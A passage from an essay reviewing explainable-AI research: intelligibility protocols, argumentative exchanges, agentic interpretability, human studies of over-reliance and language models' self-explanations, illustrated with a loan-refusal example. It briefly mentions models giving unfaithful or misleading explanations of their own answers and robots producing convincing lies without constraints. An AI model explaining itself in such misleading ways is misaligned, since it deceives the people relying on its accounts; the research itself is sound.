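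The procedure works less well for the refused woman. Her version of the rule predicts approval based on her income and debt, so she disagrees with both the prediction and the explanation. The procedure then requires her to send REJECT, and a party that sends REJECT does not try to learn anything from the message. One could avoid this by counting the refusal, which she already knows about, as her prediction.

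Baskar and colleagues define intelligibility by the tags alone:

- A session is one-way intelligible for a party if that party sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT.
- It is two-way intelligible if it is one-way intelligible for both.

They also borrow the terms "strong" and "ultra-strong" from the AI researcher Donald Michie, for whom an ultra-strong learning system also teaches its users to perform better. They apply these terms to a system across all its sessions, but a later study defines them for a single session:

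- A session is strongly intelligible for a party if every tag that party sends, apart from those that open and close the session, is RATIFY or REVISE.
- It is ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one of these is REVISE.

A session in which a party only refutes does not count as intelligible for that party. Baskar and colleagues explain that a REFUTE tag looks the same whether the sender understood the explanation and disagreed or could not follow it. The definition is therefore sometimes too strict. They describe a radiologist who assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays, and translate the verdicts into 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and 2 rejections. In one case the radiologist objected that the explanation had left out a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. The radiologist had clearly understood the explanation, but the session still counts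 as unintelligible.

In some successful systems, only the machine revises. PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s, interpreted laboratory results for pathologists and showed the rules behind each interpretation. When a pathologist refuted an interpretation, the program had to add or change a rule. Corrections by a pathologist who had never programmed expanded it from about 200 rules to 950 in roughly 120 working days.

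### A test with a language model

*Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports tests of PXP with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model either diagnosed chest X-rays or proposed ways to synthesise drug molecules, and explained its answers. In two settings a database of expert answers stood in for the human, and in two others the model worked with a chemist. Each setting had 20 sessions of up to ten messages.

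| Task and human side | Two-way intelligible | Strong for the human | Ultra-strong for the human | Ultra-strong for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, database | 19 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Drug synthesis, database | 18 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Drug synthesis, chemist with more computing expertise | 19 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Drug synthesis, chemist with more chemical expertise | 17 | 7 | 0 | 11 |

The X-ray figures are medians of five runs, while the other settings had one run each. For the second row, Mestha and colleagues describe the human side as a database in one place and as a chemist among the authors in another.

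The model made most of the recorded revisions. This was inevitable for the X-rays, because nobody updated the database and so it could never send REVISE. The zero for ultra-strong X-ray sessions therefore reflects the set-up, not how people behave. The chemists could revise, so their zeros are more informative. But a session in which a chemist first refuted an answer and later agreed with it would not count as ultra-strong either, so these zeros do not show that the chemists learned nothing.

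The strong sessions are also less impressive than they sound, because the model's first answer was acceptable and there was no disagreement to resolve. According to Mestha and colleagues, these were exactly the sessions in which both sides ratified immediately.

The high two-way scores also do not establish understanding. Of the 20 X-ray sessions, 19 count as intelligible for the database because its stored answer eventually matched the model's, even though a database cannot understand anything. A second language model judged whether the explanations agreed by checking them for consistency, but two reports can be consistent without giving the same reasons. Every message also includes the sender's own answer, so the model could have reached agreement by repeating the database's answer.

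The test for REVISE is also weaker than in the original protocol. In Mestha and colleagues' program, the model sends REVISE if its answer has changed since its previous message, even if the new answer still disagrees with the human's. The human could therefore count as intelligible to a model that gave a different answer every time, provided the model never sent REJECT.

The model's accuracy on test cases is better evidence. It rose with the length of the sessions when a database supplied the answers. In those sessions, the model revised its prediction only if doing so improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. The sessions with chemists had no such check, and Mestha and colleagues note that without one, a person's message can appear intelligible to the model without improving its later performance.

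### Exchanging arguments

PXP treats an explanation as a single item that the other party accepts or rejects. But when the woman says the bank's default figures are out of date, she is attacking one step of the bank's reasoning. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) represents such disputes as networks of arguments that support or attack one another.

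Each party gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1, then adjusts the score for the arguments that bear on it. In one of the formulas they use, an argument with starting score v, total support s and total attack t has the strength

v + (1 − v)(s − t) if s is greater than t, and v − v(t − s) otherwise.

A party is in favour of a claim if it assigns the claim a strength above 0.5, and against it if the strength is below 0.5. The parties are in conflict if their stances differ.

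Suppose the claim is that the bank should take postcodes into account, and both parties give it a starting score of 0.4. The bank has a supporting argument, that people outside the low-default areas default more often, and scores it 0.8. The claim's strength for the bank is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. The woman scores the same argument 0.5, but she attacks it with the argument that the figures are ten years old, which she scores 0.8. This reduces the supporting argument's strength to 0.1 and the claim's to 0.46, so she is against the claim.

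She now tells the bank that its figures are old. The bank has to add this attack to its own network but may choose the objection's starting score. If it chooses 0.5, the bank's argument falls to 0.4 and the claim to 0.64, so the conflict continues. If it chooses 0.9, the argument falls to 0.08 and the claim to about 0.45, and the bank changes its stance. Whether the objection settles the dispute therefore depends on how much weight the bank gives to what applicants tell it.

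The parties keep their scores private but reveal their stances on the claim, so each knows whether they still disagree. The procedure assumes that they are truthful, never withdraw an argument, and agree on which arguments support or attack which others. It also assumes that someone can express both the model's reasoning and the person's as networks. This is a large assumption about the person, because the woman would have to know what she believes and how strongly she believes it.

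Rago and colleagues tested the procedure only in simulations, with 1,000 artificial disputes for each combination of behaviours. When the machine gave a one-off explanation of up to four arguments to a silent, somewhat biased listener, 8.6% of conflicts were resolved. When both sides could argue, the rate was 18.8%, even though the machine gave every new argument a starting score of 0. With a starting score of 1, the rate was 55.5%.

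Most of that last increase came from the machine giving up its original stance. That stance prevailed in 79.3% of resolved disputes when the machine gave new arguments a score of 0, but in only 20.4% when it gave them a score of 1. As a share of all disputes, it prevailed in about 15% in the first case and 11% in the second. A machine that gives new arguments a high score agrees with people more often, whether or not they are right.

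When the machine gave new arguments a score of 0.5, it also resolved more conflicts by putting forward the argument it calculated would change the claim's strength most (48.4%) than by putting forward its strongest available argument (42.2%). A strong argument has little effect if it bears on a point that hardly matters to the conclusion.

### A model that builds a picture of its user

The neighbour has no question for the bank and no objection to its decision, so someone else has to start the conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to start it. They use "agentic interpretability" for methods in which a model helps people understand it over several turns of conversation, by working out what they know and where they are confused.

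A system can represent its user simply by drawing on something she said earlier, or it can keep an explicit record of what she knows. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. The player could also ask it questions, whereas the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study had to learn AlphaZero's concepts from its moves alone. A similar system at the bank could ask the neighbour why she thinks she was refused. If she mentioned her debt, it could tell her about the postcode before she began paying the debt off.

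The system needs an accurate understanding of itself as well as of the user, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models do not know why they behave as they do. A model with an accurate picture of the neighbour and a poor one of the bank's rule could produce a false explanation that fits her beliefs. The approach also relies on the model's cooperation, so they consider direct examination of its internal workings better for detecting deception and for other high-stakes uses.

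Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal activity, and comparing its account with the effect of the changes. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler way to combine questioning with analysis. Users upload a model and ask about it in a chat, and an assistant passes their questions to specialised analysis tools and explains the output. The answers therefore come from an analysis of the model instead of the model's own account. This assistant responds to questions, but Kim and colleagues want one that also notices what the user has failed to ask.

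Kim and colleagues make a proposal but report no experiments. One test they suggest is whether people can predict the model's behaviour in new cases after talking to it. But each person's replies shape the rest of the conversation, so sessions are hard to repeat or compare. Kim and colleagues propose using language models as stand-ins for people during development. This is cheaper, but Mestha and colleagues' database shows how easily a stand-in can meet a formal standard without anyone learning anything.

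*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) found that agents based on GPT-5 formed accurate beliefs at every level tested, including beliefs about what others believe. It cites earlier work in which smaller models could usually infer what others perceive but struggled to form and update beliefs about them. Working out what the other person believes may therefore no longer be the main obstacle, but these results do not test whether a model can use that understanding to explain itself correctly.

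### Termination, agreement and truth

The procedures offer quite different guarantees:

| Procedure | Must it end? | Must it end in agreement? | What protects against error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation | Yes | Yes, if its assumptions about the person hold | Every correction must match the robot's model |
| Explicable behaviour | There is no exchange | Only if a suitable plan exists | Nothing corrects the person |
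| Besch and colleagues' robot | No proof | No | The user can check the robot's records against the room |
| PXP | Only with a limit on repetition | No | A source of correct predictions, if either party has one |
| Argumentative exchange | Yes, when the arguments run out | No | Only the parties' honesty |
| Agentic interpretability | No | No | Separate tests of the model |

Model reconciliation always has a solution because telling the person every difference between their model and the robot's would make the two identical. This guarantees agreement with the robot's model, which may itself be wrong. If the robot has wrongly recorded a door as closed, a complete explanation will lead the person to believe it is closed too. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that, without the rule that corrections must match the robot's model, the same search could produce convincing lies.

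A PXP session can go on indefinitely, in some cases because the parties apply different standards. The clerk may consider "your area" and "your postcode" the same explanation while the woman does not, so one ratifies what the other refutes. Baskar and colleagues therefore prove their results for compatible parties, who always give the same verdict on whether two predictions match and whether two explanations agree. Even compatible parties can refute each other forever, so a modified version, PXP(k), allows each kind of repetition at most k times. The session then always ends, but the parties may still disagree.

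An argumentative exchange ends without a limit of this kind, because each party has a finite number of arguments and nobody may repeat one. Rago and colleagues prove that, under certain rules for choosing arguments, if both parties contribute and still disagree at the end, the exchange will contain arguments on both sides. A regulator could see from this record that the bank and the woman disagree about the age of the default figures, and check the figures.

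PXP is the only one of these procedures with a formal result that links agreement to truth. Suppose one of two compatible parties has obtained the correct prediction from an infallible source, which Baskar and colleagues call an oracle. If matching is also transitive, meaning that two predictions that match a third also match each other, any session that ends in full agreement leaves both parties with the correct prediction. The result does not extend to the explanation, because the oracle gives none. The neighbour and a badly informed clerk could both correctly say that the bank refused her but wrongly agree that her debt was the reason.

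## What experiments with people show

A researcher could expose the mistake that the neighbour shares with the badly informed clerk by also asking the neighbour what the bank would decide about someone in her street who had sufficient income and low debt. She would predict an approval, but the bank would refuse. Most experiments on explanations ask people for such predictions or measure how explanations change their own decisions.

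### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they have to do:

| Kind of evaluation | Who does what | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users do the real task | Loan officers decide on applications with and without explanations |
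| Human-grounded | People, often not experts, do a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict what the bank's model will decide |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formula scores the explanation | A program counts the features that each letter mentions |

Application-grounded evaluations give the most direct evidence but take up a lot of experts' time. Functionally-grounded evaluations take less effort, but a formula is a reasonable substitute for people only if earlier experiments have shown that it tracks what people understand. The overlap between a saliency map and a human mask is a functionally-grounded score, because nobody has to read or use the map.

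Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several tasks for human-grounded evaluations. In one, people choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out how to change the input to get a different output.

In simulation tasks, researchers score people's answers against the model's output, even where the model is wrong. The scores can therefore show whether an explanation taught people which features are relevant to the model and how those features combine. Someone who predicts every refusal correctly may still know nothing about who defaults, so these tasks cannot establish relevance to the outcome. Asking people to choose between explanations shows what they find convincing, and the refused woman, for example, might well choose the false letter about her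 income.

### Predicting the system

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the system's output after seeing explanations. Testing it can expose mistakes that comparing feature lists would miss. Suppose the bank tells both women that approval also requires a low-default postcode, and each adds this condition to her own version of the rule. Both now consider all three features relevant, so their overlap with the rule is perfect. The refused woman would predict the bank's decision correctly for all eight combinations of features. The neighbour would get only six right, because she still thinks people in low-default areas need both sufficient income and low debt.

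A fair test has to account for what people could predict without an explanation, and it must keep the explanation from revealing the answer. If an attribution's numbers add up to a refusal, for example, a reader can tell the decision without understanding anything else. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase design that deals with both problems. The predictor first sees an input, the model's answer and a changed input, and predicts the answer to the changed input. The predictor then repeats the task with an explanation of the original answer. Any gain in accuracy is due to the explanation. Researchers now usually call this counterfactual simulatability, although the task differs slightly from Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation.

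### Predictions, ratings and real decisions

Simulation forces people to study the explanation, but a loan officer in a hurry can ignore it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether this difference matters, using 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed four meals it considered similar.

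In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Accuracy when predicting the AI | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Trust when judging the meals (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
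| Accuracy when judging the meals, AI right | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy when judging the meals, AI wrong | 0.48 | 0.63 |

People who judged the meals caught more of the AI's errors when the explanation showed similar meals than when it listed ingredients, yet they trusted the ingredient lists more. The prediction experiment did not show this difference in accuracy, and participants in it trusted the similar meals more. The pictures may have helped because they made some of the AI's mistakes visible. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, anyone who compared the photographs could see the error.

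Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal in trust to mental effort. In a further study, 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction experiment had, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention.

The differences in trust are only about a quarter of a point or less, and all the results come from one task with a simulated AI. But both experiments gave the same main results when the researchers repeated them. The experiments show that simulation scores and ratings can mislead, but not how often. The benefit of explaining was also modest. People scored 0.46 without the AI, 0.68 with unexplained recommendations and 0.74 with explained ones, while accepting every recommendation would have scored about 0.75.

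### How people read a saliency map

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) offers a theory that predicts how people will interpret a new explanation, which the results above do not. The theory is that people expect an AI to classify a picture as they would, unless they are given an explanation. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift their belief about the AI's classification towards the label whose map it most resembles.

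Let x be the picture, c a label and e the saliency map. The person's belief that the AI chose label c follows from Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The sum runs over all the labels under consideration. P(c | x) is the prior, the person's belief before seeing the map. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), represents how readily the person would have given this map as the reason for label c. If d is the map they would draw for c, then

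p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ [1 − sim(e, d)])

so the likelihood falls exponentially as the two maps become less similar. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, which describes how people extend what they know about one thing to similar things. The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls and is the only quantity that the researchers fit to people's answers. Similarity is the cosine similarity of the two maps,

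sim(e, d) = Σ eᵢ dᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ dᵢ²)

where i runs over the pixels. It is 1 if the maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no highlighted pixel in common.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle, and someone thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the AI labelled it "dog" and a 0.2 chance that it chose "bicycle". The saliency map mostly covers the wheels. Its similarity is 0.2 to the person's drawing for "dog" and 0.7 to their drawing for "bicycle". If λ is 4, the map is exp(4 × (0.7 − 0.2)), or about 7.4, times as likely under "bicycle" as under "dog". The person's probability for "dog" then falls from 0.8 to 0.35.

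With two labels, only the difference between the two similarities matters. Suppose the labels are "husky" and "wolf", and a person would outline the same animal for either. A map of the animal matches both drawings equally well, and a map of the snow matches both equally badly, so in the theory neither map changes the person's belief about which label the AI chose. Yet someone who saw the snow map might reasonably conclude that the classifier was unreliable. The theory leaves out that conclusion because it covers only which label people think the AI gave, not what they learn about how it works.

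### Testing the theory

Yang and colleagues used 89 pictures. A standard image classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each picture, people guessed which of two labels the classifier had given, the true one or a plausible alternative. When the classifier was wrong, the alternative was its actual answer. A control group of 41 people saw only the pictures, and 46 others also saw saliency maps. In a separate task, 65 people outlined the regions that mattered for the true labels, and 72 did so for the alternatives. The researchers used the average outlines in place of the maps that people would have drawn.

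People in the control group chose the true label 73% of the time, which supports the idea that they expected the AI to label pictures as they would. Saliency maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate on pictures that the AI had misclassified, but about 3 points less accurate on pictures it had classified correctly. Predictions got worse on 33 of the 89 pictures.

The large share of errors makes the maps look more helpful than they would be with a more accurate AI. If both estimates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the maps would make people's predictions about 1 point less accurate overall. The 3-point loss could be due to chance, but even without it, the maps would improve accuracy by less than 2 points on average.

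The theory's predictions for each picture correlated with people's answers at 0.86. Yang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, unlike their six main tests, all of which supported the theory. Part of the correlation comes from the prior, since people's expectations already vary from picture to picture. A better test of the second part of the theory, the comparison of maps, is to compare the full model with the prior alone, and the full model predicted people's answers significantly better. It also did better than versions with a less natural measure of similarity or a likelihood that did not fall steadily with dissimilarity.

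The outlines represent a consensus about what matters in each picture. The researchers excluded people whose outlines differed too much from the average, which removed 95 of the 160 who had drawn regions for the true labels. They did this to remove careless participants, but the rule would also exclude anyone with an unusual idea of what is relevant. The experiment therefore supports the view that people read explanations through shared expectations. It does not show that one person's drawing predicts how that person will read a map. The theory has also not yet been tested on tables of features, such as a loan application.

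### Highlighting what people consider relevant

If people judge an explanation against what they would have highlighted, a designer could make it easier to use by emphasizing those features. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this with a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The ordinary explanation highlighted the ten words that most influenced the model's prediction, according to the attribution method LIME. The selective version greyed out the words that people would probably consider irrelevant, such as "this" and "movie". The researchers identified these words with a second, simpler model, trained on people's opinions about words in ten sample reviews.

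In the first study, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the AI's help. Some saw ordinary explanations, while others saw selective ones after either criticising the AI's highlights or listing important words themselves. Selective explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance (how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong). If anything, people who had listed their own words did worst. They had named only about 11 different words each, mostly positive ones, so the system sometimes greyed out informative words such as "best".

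The second study had 161 participants. Some saw ordinary explanations, and the others saw explanations filtered through the pooled opinions of people from the first study. Among those who judged randomly chosen reviews, the filter made a clear difference:

| | Ordinary explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI overall | 69.0% | 63.3% |
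| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

The AI was right about exactly half of the reviews, so these figures imply that agreement with its correct answers rose slightly, from 93.6% to 95.1%. People had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just trusting it less. At the model's normal accuracy of 85%, the same behaviour would raise people's accuracy by about 3 points instead of 7. Other participants in the second study judged the same 20 reviews used in the first, and the filter again made no significant difference for them. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of reviews, two of which accounted for many of the mistakes, but the evidence for a benefit still comes from only one of several comparisons.

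The filter probably worked because people know which words express an opinion about a film, so their judgments of relevance could correct the model's selection of words. When the AI was wrong, filtering raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%.

The same filter would harm the refused woman, because it would keep her income and debt but grey out her postcode, the only feature that explains her refusal. Lai and colleagues also allow for putting first the features that the person would find surprising, which would pick out her postcode. Another option, which they suggest for loan applicants, is to put first the features that the person can change. That would probably highlight her income and debt again, although changing them would achieve nothing. People who saw selective explanations also felt that they understood the model better, but nobody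 tested whether they could predict its output.

### Changing what people consider relevant

Explanations can also change people's own idea of what matters. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured this with 607 laypeople in an investment game. Each player saw ten personality traits and other characteristics of a borrower and decided whether to invest. Players who invested doubled their money if the borrower repaid and were left with nothing otherwise. They first made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's predictions, and finally the original ten again without help. In half of the design, players saw only the predictions, and in the other half they also saw LIME explanations.

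The explanations showed that the AI gave a lot of weight to how competitive and patient borrowers were, and almost none to how agreeable they were, the trait players had considered most important. While players could see the explanations, they moved all three of their own weights toward the AI's. Once the help ended, they kept giving more weight to competitiveness (149% more than at the start) and patience (59% more), but went back to relying on agreeableness. Predictions without explanations had no lasting effect on any weight.

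Players already believed that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and that patient ones were more likely to. They kept the lessons that agreed with their beliefs and dropped the one that did not. This made their decisions worse:

| Correct investment decisions | Before | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and explanations | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

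The players with explanations sometimes trusted the AI too little. When it predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, they overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only predictions. An accurate explanation of one feature's contribution had led them to reject predictions based on all ten features. The refused woman could make a similar mistake if she learned that postcodes affect the decision and concluded that nothing else does.

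A second study involved 153 German property experts, who estimated asking prices per square metre from a flat's location, whether it had a balcony and the local share of Green voters. Explanations again shifted the experts' beliefs, but confident beliefs shifted more when the explanation agreed with them. When an explanation agreed with a confident belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, each extra €100 that the AI attributed to the feature went with about €45 more in the expert's final estimate of its effect. When the explanation disagreed, the increase was about €15. For less confident beliefs, agreement made no significant difference.

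The experts then priced a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market from Frankfurt and Cologne, where the earlier flats were. In a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations gave an average price of €3,140, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. In a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600 respectively, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. The explanations described how one model priced flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, but the experts treated them as facts about the housing market, assuming that what was relevant to the model was also relevant to the outcome. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but they had applied the model's weights to a market where nobody had tested them.

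### Reliance on right and wrong answers

By the time Lai and colleagues ran their studies, several experiments had found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. Researchers commonly thought this happened because people did not engage with the explanations and took their presence as a sign that the AI was competent.

Some newer experiments are more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025), Genc, Ahsen and colleagues asked 4,302 people without medical training to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Explanations improved their performance. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked with a program that searches for the best settings for a task. Explanations improved their results and understanding without any sign of over-reliance.

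Reviews still find that explanations have mixed effects. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability. In some, heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks, while in others explanations slowed people down or failed to increase trust. According to *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), the literature suggests that explanations can improve decisions in some settings and encourage uncritical agreement in others.

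Better performance and uncritical agreement can occur together. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions, and explanations raise people's acceptance of its right answers from 80% to 90% and of its wrong answers from 40% to 60%. People's overall accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, although they miss more of the AI's mistakes. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out over-reliance, so researchers have to report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, as Buçinca's and Lai's groups did.

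The evidence on examples also conflicts. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often persuaded people to follow an AI even when it was wrong. But *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which examples were the only kind of explanation that improved people's overall performance. In the income-prediction experiment, people did worse with saliency explanations than with no AI advice. Examples may help mainly when people can judge for themselves whether the cases are alike, as they could with the churros.

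Lai's random sample is the clearest evidence here that matching explanations to people's sense of relevance helps them rely on an AI appropriately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, adds some support. It found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust suited the AI's competence, and the factors that influenced this trust included the explanations' relevance and fit with clinical reasoning. But the review also links over-reliance to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring. Buçinca's participants likewise missed more errors with the explanation they trusted more, although that experiment did not vary how well the explanations matched participants' views.

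A different danger appeared in Bauer's studies, where an explanation that matched people's beliefs strengthened those beliefs even when they led to bad decisions. The results may differ from those with film reviews because people know which words express an opinion but are poor judges of which strangers will repay them. If so, matching helps when people's sense of what is relevant is a good guide to the outcome. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, and an experiment that varied how reliable people's prior beliefs were would test it better.

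### Personalised explanations

Lai's two studies also bear on whose idea of relevance an explanation should follow. People who gave their own input found the AI more useful but the task more demanding, and they judged reviews no more accurately. The gain in accuracy came from pooled opinions. This is weak evidence against personalising, because the researchers never tested personal filters on randomly chosen reviews. Still, one person's list of 11 words is a poor record of what that person would consider relevant in the next review.

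Personalising can also mean choosing the form of an explanation. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) found that people preferred explanations in ordinary language and made fewer mistakes with them than with other forms. It proposes adapting explanations to people's performance as well as their preferences. This makes sense because Buçinca's participants preferred the explanation that led them to miss more errors. In the optimisation experiment, by contrast, the format made no difference to performance. If that holds for other tasks, designers could let people choose the format they like with little loss in performance. But each participant saw only one format, so the experiment could not test whether people do better with the one they prefer.

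The content of an explanation would matter more than its format for the two women in the loan example, because they have made different mistakes about the bank's rule. A system that learned only that both prefer short sentences could not identify which mistakes to correct.

### Whether language models' explanations help people predict them

A language model's explanation of its own answer is easy to read but may not be faithful to how the model produced that answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's answers. In their study, 28 people saw a yes/no question with an answer from GPT-4, by then an old model. They predicted GPT-4's answer to a modified question, first without its explanation and then with it.

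Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people predict more accurately, but the main effect was to increase people's confidence in predictions that were hardly more accurate.

Participants' comments suggest that they predicted well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail that did not determine the answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Similarly, if the bank's letter mentioned the woman's debt in passing, she might take the debt as a reason for the refusal.

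Larger studies use other language models to make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. They measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

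For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. Someone who had accepted the principle would have confidently predicted the wrong choice. On one task, predicting incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more likely when they differed in sex or race. This points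 more to the models having trouble describing how they weighed the most important features than to a hidden bias.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a less favourable result for open-ended prompts on which models had behaved strangely or made mistakes. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of the five predictor models. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, they gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong, which helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. The earlier success involved short lists of features, like those in a loan application, where it is easier to name the feature that mattered.

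We also can't assume that what helps a language model will help a person. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of two models acting as judges by about 15 and 31 points on average, while people gained 2 points on a sample of the questions. When one model predicted GPT-4's answers to the same questions as the participants, its predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match half the time. The database in the PXP sessions was an even poorer substitute for a person. Models also start with different knowledge than people do. On one task in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, the models did so well without help that explanations had little room to improve their decisions, while the people they were meant to represent had more to gain.

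*From Plausible to Actionable* also points out that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice, and that asking it to explain can make its answers worse. When a person wrongly predicts the model's answer, the cause may therefore be chance variation and not a bad explanation. Running each question several times would separate the two, and researchers could ask people to predict how often the model will give a particular answer instead of which answer it will give.

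## Is explanation alignment between two parties?

In Bauer and colleagues' investment game, explanations moved players' ideas of what matters towards the AI's, and the players' decisions got worse. If explaining means bringing two parties to agree on what is relevant, those explanations largely succeeded. Whether we should accept that verdict depends on an argument that Baber and colleagues' model suggests, though they do not set it out in these steps:

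1. An explanation succeeds only if the explainee comes to understand.
2. Understanding requires seeing why the cited features matter.
3. Seeing why they matter is agreeing with the explainer on what is relevant.
4. So explanation is the alignment of relevance.

### Good explanations that fail

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, build the first premise into their definition of success. They count an explanation as successful only if the model's prediction is accurate, the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user properly understands and uses it. The accuracy requirement is hard to accept, because people often want an explanation in order to find out whether the prediction is wrong. The understanding requirement is more plausible, but it also faces an objection.

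Suppose the bank writes to the woman whose application it refused: "Your postcode is outside our low-default areas. We would have approved the same application from an address inside them." Most people would understand this, but she reads it on a crowded bus and mistakes it for a request for proof of address. It would be odd to say her inattention made it a bad explanation.

A defender can reply that "explanation" means both a text and an act. The letter is a good text because it would enable most readers to understand, but the bank's act of explaining the refusal to her has failed. This reply preserves the premise but limits the argument to acts of explaining. The argument therefore does not apply to a regulator who approves a standard letter for thousands of applicants, because the regulator is judging a text.

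### Two meanings of "why it matters"

People can understand enough for their purposes without knowing the reasons behind a rule. In *Explanation as a Social Practice*, Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) point out that someone learning to drive needs to know only the parts of a car's workings that matter for driving. They also say that understanding can be partial or deep, and that partial knowledge is sometimes enough to act on quickly. If the woman learns that her postcode decided the outcome and applies to a lender that ignores postcodes, she has understood what she needed to, even if she doesn't know why this bank uses them.

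The defender should therefore distinguish a feature's role in the decision from the reason for giving it that role. She needs to know the role, but she needs the bank's reason (its default figures) only if she asks for it. In Baber and colleagues' terms, she has to understand the bank's policy but not the belief behind it. The second premise is true only on this weaker reading.

### Understanding without agreeing

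The third premise has more serious problems. The woman can understand that her postcode decided the case and still deny that it should count. She could not make this objection properly without understanding the decision.

The defender replies that this mixes up two questions. She and the bank agree about what the model used but disagree about what ought to matter. Only agreement about what the model used is necessary for understanding.

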